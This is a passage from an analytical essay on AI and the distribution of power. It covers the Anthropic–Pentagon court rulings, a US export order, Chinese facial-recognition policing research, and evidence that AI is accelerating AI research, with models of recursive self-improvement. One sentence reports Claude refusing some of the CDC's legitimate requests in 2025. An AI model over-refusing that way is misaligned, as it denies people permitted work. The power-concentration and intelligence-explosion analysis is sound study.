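|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A procurement law from 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
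| Early decision | Suspended the measures in March | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | Against Anthropic by two votes to one, September 25 |

Under the 2010 law, a supply-chain risk is the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no such danger. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or switch off a model it has already delivered. Each new version of Claude completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test it before anyone uses it in operations. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and warned of corrupted updates instead. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are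 opaque, and said the difference was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost on one broader claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order at all. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

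The D.C. Circuit gave the military much more deference and refused in April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the same order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described Anthropic's refusal, rather than espionage, as the impetus for Hegseth's decision.

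The September ruling depended on the meaning of a few verbs. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. Burke Kappler explains in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave these words neutral meanings. "Manipulate" could mean to control skilfully, and "deny" could mean to decline to grant something. On that reading, the court could consider Anthropic's actions without examining its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon found unreasonable would count as a risk.

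Kappler's organisation, a trade group for technology companies, supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral. But Henderson's objection is hard to answer. Suppose a satellite company sells images to the Pentagon under a licence that forbids passing them to other agencies. Its only offence would be enforcing terms the Pentagon had accepted. It would have no obvious way to prove it was harmless, because its motives would not matter.

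The two rulings can partly coexist because they concern different laws. As of the autumn, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its procurement under the 2018 law, while Lin's decision had struck down the wider boycott and eight civilian agencies' bans. But the courts disagreed about the Constitution, since the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had broken no constitutional limit. On October 13 Anthropic asked all of the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and they had not decided by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because that court had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

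### Eighteen days in June

The dispute over exports was much shorter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5 for approved organisations, on June 9. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic shut both off worldwide. About 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted its order on June 30. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview.

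The order was about foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too. A likely explanation is that companies that run online services know where their customers are and how they pay, but seldom know their citizenship. A company with millions of users can't quickly separate American citizens from foreign colleagues in the same office. If this explanation is right, a government can shut down a closed model for everyone by restricting some of its users in a way the maker can't enforce.

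The disruption was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that companies had built into their work over a year would do far more damage. The hypothetical hospitals that read all their scans with one foreign model would have gone 18 days without it. Lawsuits offer limited protection against a sudden cutoff. The California court moved quickly, but it still took more than two weeks to suspend the measures against Anthropic in March, nearly as long as the export order lasted.

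This kind of order would not have affected open-weight models. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to open models that were a few months behind, or to closed models from other companies. Lambert expects governments and large companies to pay for open models to avoid depending on one supplier, and this looks more plausible after June.

### A voluntary accord

On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Trump administration and leading technology companies agreed on voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On December 3 the White House announced deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI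 and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Anthropic joined the government in an agreement on AI safety while the Pentagon was still excluding it as a security risk. The standards could affect the distribution of power if they cover who may run an unreleased model and who must know about it. Outside auditors could then see some of what only company staff can see now. But the commitments are voluntary, and a president and six companies can change them more easily than a legislature can change a law. Whether the accord spreads power or mostly formalises the government's relationship with a few large companies will depend on how independent the auditors are.

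### Who had the veto

Hegseth and Trump presented the February dispute as a company trying to take over military decisions. Joel Thayer (2026) gives a more careful version of this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure what they may do. Michael gave the court an example, saying Anthropic's negotiators told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit.

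No army could plan around such a phone call in an emergency. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond these two limits, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The alleged veto therefore looks weak. The limits also protect less than Anthropic's supporters might hope, since officials determined to spy on Americans could have broken the contract without the company finding out.

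A supplier does have some power over a customer because it can withhold the next model. If the best models' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a year-old model could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model could, because 2^(12/3.6) is about 10. A company that refused to supply upgrades could considerably weaken a military customer within a year. The threat works only if no rival has an equally good model, and in February OpenAI stepped in within hours.

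The opposite interpretation is that the government was the dangerous party. Kappler warns that the D.C. Circuit has turned a law against foreign spying into a possible means of coercing suppliers. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither presents a general theory of AI and power, but the connection to the theory that AI concentrates power is a fairly direct inference. Forethought fears that rulers will no longer need people who can refuse them. As long as the military depends on private AI, the companies that make it are among those people. In February Anthropic refused, and the government replaced it and tried to punish it as a warning to others.

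On this view, competition between AI companies stops any one of them from dictating to the government, but it also lets the government find a more compliant supplier. A single dominant company would have been harder to punish but more dangerous in its own right. OpenAI's reversal on surveillance suggests that pressure from staff and the public can also act as a check, because the company added limits under such pressure after it had won the contract. If AI systems eventually replace much of that staff, this check will weaken.

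The diffusion camp can point to the many others who limited what Anthropic and the government could do. Because Anthropic had rivals, it could not hold the military to its terms, and a court stopped the government from cutting the company off from much of its business. Google, Microsoft and Amazon told customers that Claude remained available for work unrelated to defence, according to *Pentagon Blacklists Anthropic as Supply-Chain Risk, Cloud Giants Keep Claude* (Particle.news). Applying this evidence to the camp's theory is again an inference, but Michael made part of the argument himself. He said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leader in AI changes every month and perhaps every week.

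Amazon and Google had their own reasons to stand by Claude, since they part-own Anthropic and rent chips to it and would have lost a lot of money in a full boycott. It is also unclear how much the market would have protected Anthropic without the courts. The government told Lin that Anthropic was hardly being harmed, since its valuation had risen and it still spoke freely. She replied that this was because her own court had suspended the measures. She is probably right about the contractors, who would otherwise have had to choose between Claude and their military work. Competition made Anthropic replaceable, and an independent court did more than competition to keep it in business. The argument that power will stay spread out therefore depends on institutions as well as technology, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling shows that courts may defer to the military.

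### Control over a supplier is not skill with AI

The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude, which Trump and Hegseth had banned in about an hour. The BBC reported on October 5 that the military had stopped, and Prensa Libre carried the report in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had originally planned to finish by the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the same report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that had Claude built into them. One was Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence.

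Officials and suppliers say the switch went well. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Claude had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael had negotiated against Anthropic, and Palantir wants to keep the Pentagon's business, so both had reasons to say this. If they are right, even a military at war can change AI suppliers within months.

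A government official who spoke anonymously to Vincent described a less impressive situation. The official pays for Claude at home and estimated that it takes 20 minutes there to do what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not attribute the difference mainly to the quality of the models. GenAI.mil gave staff no way to connect a model to other software, build agents or use AI inside their email. Another official was requiring staff to run all their work through AI at least once before presenting it, partly to force them to learn.

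A state's capacity to use AI depends on practical details like this as well as on access to a good model. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. A government that can compel or exclude any company in its territory may still lack the staff, software and habits to use what the company makes, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow adoption predicts.

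The theory fits the Pentagon's office work better than its military operations. Michael said that the Maven work had moved to other models months before the rest of the classified systems did. The military had also reportedly used Claude in a war while GenAI.mil still couldn't put AI in an official's inbox. If governments generally adopt AI for intelligence and combat before paperwork, slow adoption overall would do little to reassure people who fear what a state can do by force.

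## Facial recognition and policing in China

Chinese police forces adopted facial recognition quickly, and economists have measured what followed. Most of the evidence so far has been about how companies and governments acquire AI, whereas the Chinese data are about a state using it on people who might resist. They offer a partial test of Forethought's claim that AI will free rulers from depending on other people.

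### What police bought after unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines about three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. It matches the contracts to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies and finds 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. In one of these contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

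When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The increase in unrest was large, at about 18 extra events when the average was 2.4, but the response was modest, at roughly 0.7 of an extra contract when the average was 1.7 a quarter. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

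There is good evidence that unrest led police to buy facial recognition. Growing cities might have had both more protests and more money to spend, so the researchers compared each prefecture with itself over time and allowed for local income, population and government revenue. They also used the weather, which can affect unrest but which police can't control. A storm can keep protesters at home, and a disaster can anger people whom officials fail to help. They used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. Purchases also rose after weather-driven unrest, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The weather could still have affected purchases in some other way, such as through local budgets, but allowing for revenue hardly changed the result.

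### Whether facial recognition reduced later unrest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it could make the technology look like a cause of protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues tested if weather that favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought more of the technology. With an average stock of police contracts, a one-standard-deviation change in the weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation larger, the same change raised unrest by 0.69, which is 0.23, or about a quarter, less. The table gives the same comparison for other purchases.

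| What the local government had more of | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | About 25% |
| Police facial recognition and cameras together | About 60% |
| Cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Facial recognition in other agencies, such as hospitals and schools | About 5%, which could be chance |

The last row counts against the idea that well-run, modern cities buy more technology and also happen to be calmer. Past unrest didn't weaken the weather's effect either, so the result probably isn't a delayed effect of earlier crackdowns.

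The 25% estimate is imprecise, though. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 50%, and chance could explain part of the gap between police and other agencies. Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition was a choice, and a police force that bought more of it may also have changed its tactics in ways the researchers couldn't see.

The result also concerns surges of unrest, not its usual level. In average weather, a larger stock of police facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest. Police may have been buying the technology where unrest was already rising, which would hide a real reduction, but the study can't show that total unrest fell. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

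Censorship could also explain the findings, because police who can track protesters may also be better at keeping protests out of the news. The researchers found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes this explanation less likely.

### What the contracts did for the suppliers

The study also followed companies that won their first police contract just after a period of high local unrest. Over the next two years, such a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of the ten were for commercial customers. The researchers attribute the increase to data the company gets through the contract, such as video from street cameras, which it can also use to develop other products.

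These companies also did better than companies that won contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. That difference shrank and became statistically uncertain in one version of the analysis that controlled for company and contract size. Companies with police contracts were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting.

If this is right, spending on repression improves AI, which then makes repression easier. But autocracy can also hold back innovation. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China's progress depends on a trade-off: surveillance supplies useful data, while censorship and control discourage creative research. *AI-tocracy* found no harm to facial-recognition companies without contracts. But it covers only facial recognition, so it can't show whether police demand drew people and money away from other kinds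 of AI.

### Selling surveillance to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. Compared with China's other advanced exports, its surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American surveillance AI did not. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

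The trade in facial recognition can spread power among states while concentrating it within them. The diffusion camp can say that many states now have the technology, so China has no monopoly on it. But the buyers are governments, and each sale narrows the gap between China and the buyer but may widen the gap between the buyer's police and the people they watch.

The evidence that these imports kept rulers in power is much weaker. Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese systems during unrest. The researchers don't claim the purchases caused this. They suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may have led to both. Of the 21 countries that imported the most during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If those six transitions had been distributed at random among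 the 44 countries, the first group would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

Purchases of American systems during unrest coincided with a similar but less certain decline, so the type of government buying a system may matter more than the country it comes from. The researchers found no decline in mature democracies after they imported systems from China. This is some reassurance that the Chinese results don't carry over directly to countries with strong courts and free elections. But mature democracies may have bought the technology for other purposes, so the finding doesn't show that their institutions would survive a leader determined to use it against them.

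In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) call for rules that would let facial recognition spread without helping autocrats. They see benefits for consumers and companies, so they do not argue for keeping the technology in a few hands.

### Language models in censorship and policing

The contracts in *AI-tocracy* all date from before 2020. The systems that police bought then could match faces, but today's language models can also read messages and summarise case files. So far, there is better evidence of how the state uses these newer systems than of what effect they have.

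In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese censorship, policing and courts for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. They found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can find and delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires online platforms to censor their users, which has created a market for tools that do it cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such tools to smaller companies. The government is also pressing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences.

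DeepSeek and most other commercial models are poor at monitoring conversations in Uyghur or Tibetan, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets. The state is therefore paying for models in these languages, explicitly to monitor and control what their speakers say. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) adds that censorship within Chinese language models seems to be tightening, citing Alex Colville of the China Media Project.

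Companies still hire human censors. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for these jobs and concluded that AI still lacks the necessary cultural and political judgement. They expect better AI to remove most of the need for human censors. The advertisements don't show how many more censors companies would need without AI.

Claims about the newest police equipment deserve more suspicion. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a Beijing exhibition where companies showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". A camera might plausibly detect a pulse, but claiming to detect a motive is far bolder, and the companies making that claim were trying to sell their equipment.

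### Fewer officers, but not none

The best evidence for the view that AI concentrates power comes from police hiring records. *AI-tocracy* finds that police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is what one would expect if AI lets a ruler do with fewer people what once required many willing officials.

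Facial-recognition policing in China is still a long way from the future Forethought describes. The software could identify a protester, but an officer had to make the arrest. The records cover only new recruits, so they don't show that the whole force shrank. Facial recognition may have reduced the number of officers a ruler needed without making the remaining ones more obedient.

*AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law as broad as China's ethnic unity law, which took effect in the summer of 2026. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. The argument is plausible if the government wants to check what most families say. But the government could instead punish a few families and rely on fear to keep the others quiet, as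 governments did long before AI.

Fergus Ryan, lead author on *The party's AI*, gives a more general version of the camp's view in a 2026 Global Issues interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. He describes a many-layered Chinese AI system designed to expand state control.

### How much depends on the state that buys it

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about companies and workplaces, so applying it to Chinese policing is an inference. Their theory of slow adoption fits these purchases poorly, as it does the Pentagon's military operations, because police bought facial recognition within a quarter of unrest. Their claim that people stay in charge fits better, since officers still ran the systems and made the arrests.

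Citizens also have AI tools, but the police can punish people for how they use them. According to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026), police investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI to create "online rumors" in the first half of 2026, and took action against more than 190 people. The police decide which posts to treat as rumours, so the cases may involve both harmful lies and inconvenient truths.

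A more persuasive point for the diffusion camp is that better administration isn't the same as unchecked rule. People's Daily Online's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes an AI agent for a Shanghai neighbourhood that answers residents' questions and includes maps of security and public services. Ji Jing's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), also from state media, calls AI a main driver of China's safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025, but a single year's fall doesn't show that AI was the cause. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare places that had more AI with similar places that had less, as *AI-tocracy* did for unrest.

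If AI did prevent some of those crimes, it made residents safer while increasing the state's capacity to police them. That could be good for residents in a country where courts and voters can restrain the police, but Chinese residents have fewer ways to stop the police from using the same cameras against a protest. Institutions are therefore central to both camps' arguments, because they affect who benefits from the technology as well as how well it works.

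China's own institutions also limit what its leaders can do with AI. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and found that coordination between surveillance systems was "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), a RAND report by Mei and Jake Rinaldi, found that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security, but the bureaucracy that carries out the work is still fragmented. The report calls AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", and warns that it may create new vulnerabilities.

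The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* covers contracts signed by prefectures, but not those signed by provinces or the central government. It is therefore evidence that local police gained power over residents, but it can't show whether Xi gained power over the police. New AI platforms are meant to help the central government see more of what is happening locally. If they work, they could make it less dependent on local officials who hide problems, which would concentrate power within the state as well as over the public.

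## AI systems doing AI research

Unlike the police forces in the Chinese studies, which bought their AI from outside suppliers, AI companies make their own and increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Both camps treat this evidence as decisive. If better AI speeds up AI development, a company could turn a small lead into a large one before its rivals caught up. If something else limits the pace, a lead of a few months should stay about as useful as it has been since 2020. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued that the theory of AI as normal technology holds unless some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

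### Two labs three months apart

Suppose two labs build one generation of models after another, and each generation improves in ability by the same amount. The labs are identical except that the follower starts three months after the leader. If every generation takes six months, the follower is always half a generation behind.

Suppose each generation of AI helps to build the next, so that each takes 25% less time than the one before. The leader needs 6 months for the first generation, 4.5 for the second and about 3.4 for the third. The follower goes through the same sequence three months later. By the time a generation takes only six weeks, that three-month delay puts the follower about two generations behind.

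However, AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose the first generation takes six months, with three spent on researchers' work and three on experiments and training, which have to wait for chips. If AI shortens only the researchers' part, by 25% with each generation, a generation can never take less than three months. The follower is then never more than one generation behind.

| Months since the leader started | Gap at constant speed | Gap with feedback | Gap with feedback limited by experiments |
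|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 generations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 21 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

In all three cases, the follower reaches every generation exactly three months after the leader. Feedback alone doesn't lengthen the lead in months, but it increases the amount of progress those three months represent. The unlimited case can't last, because its generation times add up to 24 months and the leader would have to finish infinitely many generations by then. Progress must slow before that point, and much of the disagreement is about how soon.

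The lead in months can grow only if the labs differ in some other way. Suppose each generation takes the leader six months, three for the researchers' work and three for experiments. A follower with half as many chips needs six months for the experiments, so it takes nine months per generation and falls another three months behind each time. As AI shortens the researchers' part, the leader's time approaches three months and the follower's approaches six, so the follower drops from two-thirds of the leader's speed to half. On these assumptions, automating research makes chips matter more. Copying makes them matter less, because a follower that learns from the leader's models or hires its staff can skip some of the experiments.

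Tom Davidson of Forethought breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) points out that progress accelerates only if the whole loop is strong enough. When experiments limit progress, the second stage is weak because extra labour achieves little without extra chips.

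### Tasks that take people a day or more

The best-known public measure of whether AI can do this kind of labour is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the paper, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

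These tasks suit AI because a program can check the result, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Research also requires judgement, and METR tested some of that in its update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

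The speed of the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people need. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

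Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but not the growth since early 2025, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

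In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection, that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference amounts to about 18 months of progress. That would delay the automation of research without preventing it. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the AI's performance on real work will fall further behind its benchmark results each month. Four months is a short period, though, and the figure depends on which tasks staff choose to give the AI as well as on what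 the AI can do.

### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the company's code contributions at over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude's share was over 90% in September and that the typical engineer merged more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Useful work is unlikely to have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, so either the two documents count code differently or the amount of code has become a very poor guide to output.

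In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI was speeding up the employees' labour by a factor of about 1.55.

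Anthropic also cites tests with a fixed goal. It regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another test, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

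Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to the session's outcome, then compared the proposal with what the researcher did. Proposals from Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor, the rise between models is more informative than either figure alone, and the results don't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

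Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the broadest figure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and outsiders can't easily check them. A method that consistently overrated Claude's role would inflate the 26%, but it couldn't by itself produce such a steep rise. The rise could still be misleading if the method became more generous over time, or if staff began giving Claude more of the kinds of work that the method counts.

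### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders have measured whether this work makes the models improve faster. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

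Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 until then. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the ratio fell to 1.4.

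METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

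METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. If so, Anthropic has learned something about speeding up research that is valuable to its competitors, and it is trying to keep it secret.

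In the two-lab example, where experiments take up half of the original research time, research can at most double in speed. Anthropic would already be close to that limit. If its pace keeps rising without a surge in compute, experiments must hold research back less than the example assumes. Davidson similarly argues that a doubling from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. He now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but has become only moderately more confident that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

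METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that compared two models. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task, so it can't show how much faster a whole research programme would go.

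### The feedback has begun inside the leading companies

People who think AI concentrates power believe that the process Forethought described in 2025 is under way, and that the companies furthest ahead benefit first. Those companies' staff use models that outsiders can't. The case for acceleration in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) depends partly on those models. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but that explanation no longer fitted the data when METR added internal models. If this is right, outsiders will tend to notice an acceleration late.

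Leading companies can also afford to use far more AI in their research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the 10% of its researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. If those figures are per person, $7,000 a day comes to about $1.75 million over 250 working days, more than most university laboratories could spend on one researcher.

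In August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed where this could lead. *Dylan Patel* (2026), the published interview, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. The two speakers could not settle whether anything would counter centralisation. In the two-lab example, the difference in chips is what makes the follower fall further behind, which supports their concern about compute.

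### Why delegating work may not speed up progress

Narayanan replied to Anthropic's chart of research led by Claude. He welcomed the company's openness but argued that delegating tasks to AI is several steps away from an intelligence explosion. In his account, people can delegate a task without automating it, automate a task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress.

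He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams, yet they still need engineers. These teams release software somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that users have gained much. He also cites science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. If everyone uses similar models, their ideas may become more alike, and a company might not notice the loss of variety for years.

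Narayanan expects AI to take over anything people can specify as a task. People would still do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise, so they would remain a bottleneck. He thinks this is good because it lets them keep control. Anthropic's highest level of automation was still at 0% on the chart. Narayanan predicts that even automating every task in most intellectual jobs would cause no sudden break.

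METR's assessment answers part of this argument because it measures how good the models became, not how much work Claude did. A near-doubling on that measure is evidence of faster progress, but the measure relies on well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and warned that other work might not have sped up as much.

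Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits outside the laboratory also slow the adoption of AI, such as the need for real-world data and for people to change how they work. These limits could give rivals years to catch up in any one market. They apply much less to AI research, where the company uses its own tools, can test a new one the same day and already has the data. Slow adoption elsewhere can therefore delay the effects of a company's lead without stopping the lead from growing.

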